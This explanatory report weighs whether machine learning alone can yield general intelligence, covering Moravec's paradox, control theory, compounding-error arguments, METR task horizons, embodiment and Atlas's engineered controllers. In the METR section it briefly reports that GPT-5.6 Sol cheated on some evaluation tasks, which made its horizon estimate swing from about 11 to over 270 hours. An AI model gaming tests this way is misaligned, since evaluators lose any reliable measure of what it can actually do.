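# Can machine learning alone reach general intelligence, or does it need control theory, hardware and other engineering?

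## What would it mean for machine learning alone to reach general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do almost anything a person can, rather than one job such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but progress has been uneven by any of them. According to *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains models to run robots, large language models (the programs behind chatbots) could by late 2025 solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write down the answer with a pencil. The company's own robots were having trouble handling an orange at the time.

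The orange came from a list of fifteen chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson posted in September 2025 as a challenge to robot makers. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson put peeling one by hand among the hardest, because the fingertips have to press hard and move precisely at the same time. He allowed a robot ten times as long as he needed himself. Physical Intelligence's robot still could not do it with its gripper alone and used a metal tool, which broke the rules. In April 2026, a Chinese company's robot peeled one without a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds. Neither report mentions an independent timing.

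Some forecasters expect continued progress in machine learning, the methods behind the olympiad results, to lead to AGI. Others think AGI will also require control theory, mechanical design, materials and sensing, since working robots depend on all of these. Much of the disagreement is about what "alone" and "general" mean.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. Machines tend to be good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* traces the idea to a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. A computer can beat a strong chess player, but getting a robot to pick one chess piece out of a cluttered pile is a hard engineering problem.

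This remark is about relative difficulty and doesn't prove that the hard part will stay hard. The division between easy and hard tasks also doesn't match the division between mental and physical ones. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) pointed out that humanoid robots can now do backflips, but many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Acrobatics are therefore poor evidence of general manual skill. The likely reason for the gap is that a backflip happens on a known floor with a body whose weight and motors the engineers have measured, while the conditions in a kitchen are not known in advance.

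Physical Intelligence gives two reasons why tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. The first is the common evolutionary explanation that human ancestors rarely needed calculus but had to handle physical objects every day, so people are very good at it and badly underestimate what it involves. The second is a lack of data. The web is full of mathematics but has almost nothing on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words.

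If the trouble is missing data, recording enough robot activity should fix it, as argued by Physical Intelligence, which has a business interest in that approach. The evolutionary answer does not imply that more data would be enough. Sridharan (2025), a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, says in *Back to the Future of Integrated Robot Systems* that human motor skills evolved to solve some very hard engineering problems and are expensive to reproduce. He also doubts that copying human arms and hands would be enough, so his account does not support the view that the problem is only one of hardware.

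### Feedback, policies and learning

A household thermostat shows how engineers controlled machines before machine learning. It measures the room's temperature, turns the heater on if the room is colder than the target and off if it is warmer, and then measures again. Each new measurement includes the effect of the last action and determines the next one. This loop is called feedback, and it lets the thermostat correct for heat lost through an open window without detecting the window itself.

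A room with a thermostat can still overshoot its target temperature, because the radiator stays hot after the heater goes off. A thermostat that reacts to every tenth of a degree will also switch the heater on and off all day. Control theory is the mathematics of using measured outputs to choose inputs that keep a physical system stable and make it follow a target. In a robot arm, the measured output might be the angle of the elbow and the input how hard its motor pushes, corrected many times a second.

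A policy is any rule that turns observations into actions, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it. The thermostat's rule ("below 19 degrees, heat") is a very simple policy. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples or a score to maximise, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the examples or score well. For robots, the examples mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Holson describes the standard recipe as recording a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, then training a network to mimic the recordings.

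Most robots of the past few decades ran on a modular pipeline, made of separate stages that engineers design and test one by one. The perception stage locates objects, the planning stage selects actions, and the control stage moves the motors. End-to-end learning replaces these stages with one network that maps raw inputs to final outputs. *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), a talk by a research scientist at Google, illustrates the difference with speech transcription. Older systems split the audio into segments, identified the phonemes, and combined them into words and then sentences. An end-to-end system goes from sound to text in one learned step and, given plenty of data and computing power, does it much better.

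One advantage of the pipeline, as Reddy notes in *A Case for Robot Learning*, is that engineers can build and debug the pieces separately. Reddy also calls such systems brittle, and the Google talk shows why with the example of spreading jam on toast. A programmer would write one routine to hold the slice, another to scoop the jam, and another to spread it. But the toaster might be unplugged, the jar might be nearly empty, or the only slice left might be the end of the loaf, lying crust side up. Each surprise needs its own code, and there are endless possible surprises. The speaker concluded that writing all of reality down by hand is hopeless, but did not claim that learning can do everything.

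### How robotics split

Today's divide between classical and learned robotics grew out of what happened in other fields. Robotics already had its pipeline when end-to-end networks overtook staged systems in speech recognition, computer vision and language processing, and researchers at Google and elsewhere set out to see whether the same would happen with robots. By 2021 they had a system that could grasp unfamiliar objects using one ordinary colour camera and the arm's current position. But according to the Google talk, control theory was still ahead on some tasks, and there was an "ideological divide" over how much a robot should learn. Supporters of learning could point to the record in other fields, which Richard Sutton had summed up in 2019 as the "bitter lesson" that general methods exploiting more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Russ Tedrake, a leading control theorist,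 replied, according to Reddy, that a wholly end-to-end approach gives up the rigour and understanding of classical robotics. In one of Tedrake's projects, a robot used linear models and control theory to push chopped carrots around a cutting board.

Plenty of work falls between the camps. Dex-Net, a grasping project that Reddy describes, uses a network to predict which grasps will succeed but does not connect the network to the motors. Sridharan's group had a robot arm learn a simple model from a single demonstration to predict its next sensor readings. Whenever the readings differed from the prediction, the robot revised the model and retuned a conventional control law, and it moved smoothly across unfamiliar surfaces. According to the Google talk, the more knowledge engineers build in at the start, the less data the system needs. People disagree about whether built-in knowledge becomes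 a handicap once data is plentiful.

### Foundation models, robot models and harnesses

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Language models are the best-known kind, and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, are another. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026.

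A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further on robot data so that it outputs robot actions. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a 2026 Scientific American interview, Holson says the appeal is that training on text and images has already given the model information about teapots and water, so the robot training does not have to begin with basic geometry.

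Physical Intelligence used Holson's chores to test how much the robot data adds. It trained its VLA, π0.6, a little further on each chore, using under nine hours of recordings for most of them. The resulting policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. The company then gave the same further training to a standard vision-language model that had no earlier robot training. That model never completed a chore and got on average 9% of the way through. These are the company's own trials, and a 52% success rate is far from dependable, but the comparison shows that machine learning and training on internet data are separate things. Someone who doubts that web data will ever produce a robot handyman could therefore still expect machine learning to do so.

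Any model needs software around it, called a harness, to act on the world. The harness gives the model observations and tools, manages its memory and carries out its outputs. On a computer, a harness might send the model a picture of the screen and turn its reply into a mouse click. On a robot, it might send camera images and let the model give commands such as "move the gripper five centimetres left", while older code works out the joint angles.

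### What "alone" and "general" can cover

On the strictest reading, "alone" means the trained network and nothing else. A looser reading, network plus software, also allows a harness and any computers and robots already on the market, including their built-in motor controllers. The loosest reading, network plus engineering, also allows bodies, sensors and controllers that people designed for the purpose. A purpose-built controller is software too, but it belongs with the engineering because it is based on someone's understanding of how the machine moves.

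One of Holson's laundry chores shows why the distinction matters. Physical Intelligence did not attempt to hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve. Training cannot change the gripper's width. The company said it should fix this in the next hardware revision, which is a good plan, but success would then count as an achievement of "network plus engineering" rather than "network plus software".

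"General" can refer to cognitive or physical ability. Cognitive generality is the ability to do the tasks a person can do through a computer, and physical generality is the ability to do the manual tasks people do, with whatever body is available. Both require performance at human level or better, which includes speed and reliability as well as eventually completing the task. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports on a purpose-built machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The company claims a 99.5% success rate, but the robot folded only 68% of what a human worker would have. The machine is useful, but it is still below human level at its one task.

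| What "alone" admits | Cognitive generality | Physical generality |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | Little dispute: a bare network cannot open a file or press a key | Little dispute: a bare network cannot move anything, and "end-to-end" robots also run hand-written code |
| Network plus software | Serious dispute: will better models and harnesses be enough for all computer work? | Serious dispute: can better models get general manual skill out of existing robots? |
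| Network plus engineering | Little separate dispute: a special body adds little to work done on a computer | Serious dispute: how long will it take, and how much of the result will be learned? |

Few people defend either cell in the top row when it is spelled out, though the term "end-to-end" can suggest that they do. Sridharan calls the label incorrect because designing such systems takes considerable engineering based on knowledge of the task. The Google speaker, who firmly took the other side, gave an example of this. His team's training data reflected the settings of hand-written motion code, including the acceleration limits on the joints, and the learned policy got worse when a colleague changed that code. The two men agree on these facts but disagree about the right-hand column further down, where Sridharan wants deep networks to be one tool among many and the speaker wants them to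 do nearly everything.

Anyone who thinks that real understanding requires a body would treat the bottom-left cell as disputed. On that view, a machine could not master even office work without physical experience. The definition of cognitive generality is compatible with either position, since it depends only on whether the tasks get done.

Other apparent disagreements disappear once each claim is put in its own cell. The company Physical Intelligence says that language models by themselves do not solve physical intelligence. A forecaster who expects language models to take over most computer work within a few years can agree, because the forecast belongs in the left column and the company's statement in the right. Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six, with reliability and safety as the main obstacles. He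 warned that a demonstration that works may fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. His estimate is about physical work in a product people can buy, so it gives almost no information about when a machine could do an accountant's job.

The columns are not fully independent, however. A system with cognitive generality could presumably do engineering, since engineers do much of their design work on computers, and it might then design the gripper that fits the sleeve. Whether machine learning would then have reached general intelligence "alone" depends on whether the word excludes all engineering or only engineering by people.

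## What are the arguments that end-to-end learning will fall short?

One argument is that machine learning has never worked alone, if "alone" excludes engineering by people, because people have engineered parts of every learned system so far. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, has made this argument since 2019. Other critics predict that learned systems will fail in practice. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that small errors accumulate until long outputs are worthless. He and several others also think that today's networks lack a component that intelligence needs. Around 1990, Brooks argued that the missing component was a body.

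### Hidden engineering

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a claim about history, with examples from games, speech and vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding chess knowledge. Twenty years later, search succeeded in Go too, combined with learning from self-play. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to treat it as fixed, which leaves human knowledge as almost the only thing they can add. That knowledge helps at once, but it also tends to complicate the program. The program then gains less from the next generation of computers, and a simpler one overtakes it.

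Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied six days later that learning systems still depend on human knowledge, which has moved into the design of the networks and the choice of training data. Image-recognition networks of the time were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so they recognise a cat in the corner the same way as a cat in the middle. People designed that in, and Brooks reckoned that learning it from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also described a network that read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake that nobody who knows stop signs are red would make. Engineers could add labelled pictures until the network gets this right, but Brooks counts choosing and labelling those pictures as building in human knowledge, just like writing a colour-correction stage.

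Sutton had already granted part of this. In his essay he mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he treats these as a small remainder of built-in knowledge. The question is whether that remainder shrinks as computation grows, and for images it did. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut each picture into square patches and fed them to the kind of network that handles text, without the usual stack of convolutions. This did worse than convolutional networks on medium-sized training sets, but matched or beat them on very large ones. The result fits Sutton's pattern, although the built-in knowledge clearly helped until data became plentiful.

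In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks extended the argument to speech and text, concluding that learning succeeded where engineers already knew how to capture the right data. Before a speech network learns anything, ordinary software samples the sound perhaps 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that carry consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and turns each slice into frequency bands. Much of this goes back to telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls on a wire and so had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. For text, a tokeniser splits the input into pieces from a list of about 50,000, and each piece then becomes a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). Brooks thinks engineers do not yet know how to capture the right data for touch.

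Text is the weakest case for Brooks's argument. By his own account, an algorithm picks the tokens from statistics and learning sets the numbers that represent them, so people contributed the idea of a tokeniser but little knowledge of English. The same tokeniser also works for contracts, poems and code. Engineers build such an input stage once per medium, and they have already built it for text, sound and pictures. Brooks's argument therefore rules out "network only", which hardly anyone defends, but gives no reason to expect "network plus software" to fail at office work. The argument is stronger for physical work, if touch needs an input stage that nobody has designed.

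His complaint about the cost of computation also applies mainly to robots. In 2019 he estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain, and reported that some chip designers thought the doubling time for computation per chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. If computation stops getting cheaper, the mechanism Sutton relies on weakens, and further growth in computation requires more spending. A chatbot company can keep its computers in a data centre, but a mobile robot has to carry them or depend on a radio link.

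### Compounding error

A language model writes one token at a time, basing each one on everything it has written so far. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land.

His best-known reason is that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. Suppose each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the range of correct answers. If errors are independent and no later token can repair one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small e is. If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time.

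If the model corrects 90% of its errors, only one token in ten thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the same answer is right 90% of the time.

| Length of answer | No repair (e = 0.001) | 90% of errors repaired (e = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | under 0.01% | 37% |

At 10,000 tokens, the model with repair is back at 37%. Repairing a fixed share of errors delays the collapse until tasks are ten times longer, but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the share repaired would have to keep rising with the length of the task.

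LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, recounted in Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). His argument also assumes that errors are never repaired, which is at least as strong an assumption, and recent defences of the argument keep it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an early mistake. That is the point in dispute for a system that rereads and corrects its drafts. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay from noise added at every step, but also finds that splitting a task into segments and resetting between them, which a harness can do, suppresses the decay.

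Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the premise that every token carries the same risk of error. Most words in a sentence are easy to predict from the ones before, and the studies they collect suggest that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If k of a text's n tokens are key tokens of this kind, the chance of a correct answer is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k). The error rate on the other tokens, e_non, is close to zero, so the result depends mainly on k. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. The argument therefore works only if k grows more slowly than n, which they propose as a hypothesis, and they describe the whole framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation".

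Language models do worse in tests than either side's algebra predicts. *LongProc* (2025) tested models on long, structured outputs and found that the error rate per entry mostly rose as the output got longer, so accuracy fell faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses an older test in which accuracy at multiplication was 59% for three-digit numbers and 4% for four-digit ones. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and sixteen for four-digit ones, so a constant error rate per product would have predicted about 39% accuracy on the four-digit problems. In another test, GPT-4o judged pairs of claims about long novels, one true and one false, and got both right in 55.8% of pairs. The difficulty rose with the number of passages the model had to combine, not with the length of the book.

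*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers part of the explanation. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of this group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers planted false totals in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the model did on later turns. A model becomes more likely to make a mistake when the record contains its earlier ones, and making the models bigger did not fix this.

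Training models to reason in writing before answering greatly increased the number of steps they could complete in one go. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and the next best model managed 432. All of these models write one token at a time, and the reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. In LeCun's formula, extra tokens can only lower the chance of success. Reasoning adds thousands of tokens and raises that chance, which contradicts the formula's premises. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) distinguishes the algebra, which is correct, from the open question of whether it describes systems that check their work.

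Sinha and colleagues also use the same algebra to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. At p = 99% that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

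### Copying an expert

The argument that errors compound is harder to dismiss for robots, because many of them learn by imitation and a robot cannot undo a wrong movement. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. A learner copying an expert has some probability of erring at each step, even in situations like those the expert encountered. One error can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow, and in the worst case it never recovers.

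*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates how many steps an imitator loses to its first error in a task of T steps. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and the remaining T − t + 1 steps are lost. Summing over all t gives an expected loss of at most T²e steps, or T if that is smaller. With e = 0.001, the bound is 10 lost steps for a task of 100 steps and all 1,000 for a task of 1,000. The actual sums are lower, about 5 and 368, but the loss is still about seventy-five times as large for a task ten times as long.

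Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner act, have the expert label the situations it reaches with the correct action, and retrain the learner on the enlarged dataset. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it beat earlier methods. With DAgger, the loss grows roughly as uTe, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a step, u is 1 and the loss falls to 0.1 steps for the short task and 1 for the long one. If a robot drops a glass, however, no expert can undo the mistake, so u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

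Theory gives a stronger guarantee for text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies learners trained with logarithmic loss, as language models commonly are. This loss is higher when the learner gives the expert's actual choice a lower probability. If the expert is deterministic and its rule is among a limited set of candidates, the bound on the difference between the learner's whole sequence of choices and the expert's shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and it does not depend on the length of the task.

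In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a learner's small errors in copying an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions vary smoothly, as the angle of a motor-driven joint does. A learner never reproduces such actions exactly, and its errors can grow this way even on a machine that settles down by itself after a push. The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. The expert's corrections for one would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies smoothly will make small errors grow rapidly on one of them.

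The theorem covers only smooth, simple policies that learn from demonstrations alone, and roboticists have ways around it. They can have the policy commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or generate actions by refining random noise (a diffusion policy). Both methods reduced the error in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, and more varied demonstrations help in theory. But on a test system they designed to be difficult, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy. They also show that if the machine is unstable to begin with, as anything balancing on two legs is, demonstrations alone are not enough in general, whatever the learning method. The learner then also needs practice on the machine, an expert it can consult, or knowledge of how the machine moves, which is the starting point of control theory.

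### METR's task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) estimates the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

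These numbers are consistent with LeCun's formula. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate per minute of human work, GPT-4's horizon implies a rate of about 18% a minute and GPT-5's about 0.3%, but each model's chance of success would still fall exponentially as tasks get longer. *The Architecture of Errors* makes the same point, that the doubling of horizons compares successive generations of models and has no bearing on how a single model's success rate decays. The horizons do refute the claim that models that write one token at a time are "doomed", because the implied error rate fell about sixtyfold in two and a half years while the models continued to write that way. METR's paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and LeCun's formula leaves out that ability.

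There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the horizons. All the original tasks were software engineering or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so it is hard to distinguish the strongest models with this suite. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

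### Missing parts

LeCun's alternative to language models consists mainly of a world model and a planner. The world model is a network that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The planner tries out sequences of actions on the world model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Control engineers have long done much the same thing with hand-written physical models, a method called model predictive control. LeCun's proposed world model, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of the next situation and leaves out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf.

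LeCun also favours energy-based models, which score a complete answer instead of building it token by token. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that a model that scores the whole answer at once isn't locked into early mistakes, but turning its scores into probabilities would require a sum over all possible answers, which are far too many to add up. A language model avoids that sum by working one token at a time. Reasoning models can correct some early mistakes, since they draft, check and revise before they answer. LeCun was still unconvinced in September 2026, when the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

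Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks end-to-end learning lacks symbols. A rule such as "copy whatever you are given" contains a variable that can stand for anything, including things never seen before. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a small network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, and when given an odd number, the network did not copy the final 1. Marcus has since argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules, knowledge and reasoning, for instance in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020).

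Some evidence from robotics supports hybrid approaches. Sridharan describes software agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They combined logical reasoning with very simple learned models of the other agents, and performed at least as well as the leading data-driven methods while using about 5,000 training examples instead of a million. The results come from his own group and from narrow domains, and they don't show whether the advantage lasts once data is plentiful.

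The most radical argument is that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet and that language models do not have. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. His evidence is the human cortex, which he takes to be a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, specified by a rather small genome. Byrnes expects that once someone finds the algorithm, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. His rough guess is that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

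The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, but answers that some ideas that are simple in hindsight still took decades, such as the modern mathematics of cause and effect. This is fair, but the cortex only proves that some algorithm can do what people do, not that language models can't. Byrnes says he will not argue for that half of his view in the same piece. Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* has a similar gap. It compares deep learning to the aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no aeroplane will ever reach, but Brooks admits that he started with the belief and then looked for an analogy to fit it.

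LeCun and Byrnes doubt that language models will reach general intelligence, but both expect some other kind of machine learning to do so. LeCun's JEPA is a neural network, and the undiscovered algorithm Byrnes expects is a learning algorithm. People often cite the two as sceptics about machine learning, which is misleading for the question of this report. Byrnes extends his view to robots. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, without a research project beforehand, and he expects a future AI to do the same. He is therefore more optimistic about "network plus software" for physical work than most of the people who build robots. Of LeCun, Byrnes and Marcus, only Marcus wants people to supply something other than learning.

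### Intelligence without a body

In papers such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that intelligence needs a body. Most AI programs of the time worked on descriptions typed in by a programmer, which Brooks thought skipped the difficult part. Drawing on the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, he guessed that reasoning, which evolved late, was comparatively easy once a creature could see and move. He also thought a machine would not really know what its symbols meant unless its own sensors and motors connected them to the world. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors fairly directly to motors.

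If so, a machine without a body should be unable to do even office work. Yet by 2025 Brooks conceded that language models had done far more than anyone expected with no experience of anything but language. He called the change "head spinning" for most researchers, including himself.

Models without bodies have advanced a good deal since then. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, corrected and shortened the set in between. Mathematics is also the field where a body should matter least. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of Brooks's idea, because it consists of small interactive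 games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test launched in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached at least 62.7%.

For tasks done through a computer, the evidence is now strongly against the claim that each new machine needs a body of its own. A defender of embodiment can answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, so they have bodily experience at second hand. That may well be true, but it changes the claim to one about where knowledge originally comes from, and a forecaster only needs to know whether the machine itself must have a body. The claim could still hold for physical work, where text might not convey things like how a wet glass feels.

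### How much of the record belongs to the network?

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on the day the model launched in September 2026, reports two scores for Astra on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and which ARC Prize uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI to decide what the model sees of its earlier moves and notes. Changing the software around the model therefore closed almost all of the gap to a perfect score, and even for the lower score, Astra needed a harness to pass moves between it and the test.

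METR's horizons also measure the network and software together, because METR runs most models inside its own agent software, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough idea of what the network does by itself. It tested Astra without letting it write out any reasoning, and found a 50% horizon that was probably between 15 and 40 minutes of human work. The range is wide because Astra scored close to the test's ceiling, but 30 minutes was about what the same forecasters had expected for the end of the decade. The network alone is improving fast too, but the much longer horizons of frontier models depend on written reasoning, tools and a harness.

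In mathematics, the most useful outside software is the proof checker. A program such as Lean checks a formal proof line by line and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. People programmed it with explicit logical rules, and it does not learn. It also deals with the simplest form of LeCun's problem. Suppose a model gets a long proof right only 37% of the time. If its attempts are independent and the checker rejects every wrong one, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass. The checker does not guarantee that the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. When OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, many came with Lean proofs, and the company said that results without them could contain errors.

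In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus counts such combinations as wins for neurosymbolic AI. He has a point that these systems are more than a network, since Lean and Python are symbolic systems and models do better with them. But both are ordinary software that already existed, and the same Lean program checks every proof. If models can get the symbolic machinery they lack from free software, its absence from the network is not much of an obstacle to cognitive generality.

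For computer work, the remaining objection is that language models may still lack something needed for long projects that no program can check. Byrnes's example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. No program can check a business plan the way Lean checks a proof, and it may take years to find out whether the plan worked. Much of what the founder needs to know is also not in any training data, because it only becomes true along the way. Nobody has measured whether harnesses with better memory will be enough for this or whether it will take LeCun's world models or a new learning algorithm, and METR's longest tasks take a person a day or two.

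## How does a conventionally engineered robot combine control theory, mechanics and sensing?

For about a decade, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas walked, danced and did backflips using controllers that engineers wrote based on the physics of its body. Atlas shows how far control theory, mechanics and sensing can go without a learned policy, and which jobs any learned replacement has to do. The example is relevant to general physical ability, but has almost nothing to do with office work.

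*Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot* (Kuindersma, Deits and colleagues, 2015) is one of the most detailed accounts of such a robot. Russ Tedrake, the control theorist who objected to wholly end-to-end robots, was a co-author. The team, from MIT, used an Atlas in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest that the US military's research agency held in 2013 and 2015. Several teams in the contest wrote their own software for the same robot. The Atlas described in the paper is a hydraulic machine 188 cm tall, weighing 155 kg, with 28 powered joints.

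Their software was a modular pipeline whose layers ran at very different speeds.

| Layer | What it works out | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Footstep planner | Where each foot will go | Once per plan, taking 1 to 10 seconds |
| Laser correction | Where the robot is on a map | 40 times a second |
| Pelvis filter | Position, tilt and speed of the pelvis | 333 times a second |
| Whole-body controller | Accelerations and torques for all joints | About 800 times a second |
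| Joint loop | Current to each hydraulic valve | 1,000 times a second |

### Working out where the robot is

Before Atlas can take a step, its software has to estimate the position and speed of every part of the body. Sensors on the hydraulic pistons give the joint angles. An inertial measurement unit in the pelvis measures acceleration and rate of turn. The software can get position by integrating the acceleration twice, but any small constant error in the acceleration then causes a growing error in position. Strain gauges in the feet show which foot is carrying weight. The joints have no force sensors, so the software infers their forces from the pressure in the pistons.

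To combine these readings, the software assumes that a foot bearing weight stays still for a few milliseconds. The leg's joint angles then show how the pelvis is moving relative to that foot. A Kalman filter merges this estimate with the inertial data, weighting each source according to how noisy it is. When Atlas stood still, the raw joint readings implied pelvis speeds that scattered by 7.6 cm a second, and the full filter reduced that scatter to 1.4 cm a second. The engineers also had to solve problems specific to this robot, such as filtering out the vibration from the hydraulic pump, which shook the inertial sensor 85 times a second.

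Even so, the estimate typically drifted by 1.2 to 1.5 cm per step. Kuindersma and colleagues corrected the drift by comparing laser scans with a map the robot had made while standing still for about 30 seconds. They tested the correction on six steps built from cinder blocks, using a fixed plan. Atlas climbed to the top with the correction on, but with it off, the robot caught its trailing foot on an edge at the fourth step and fell. The team still usually left the correction off in the contest, because they could not test it beforehand among a moving outdoor crowd.

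### Choosing footsteps and joint angles

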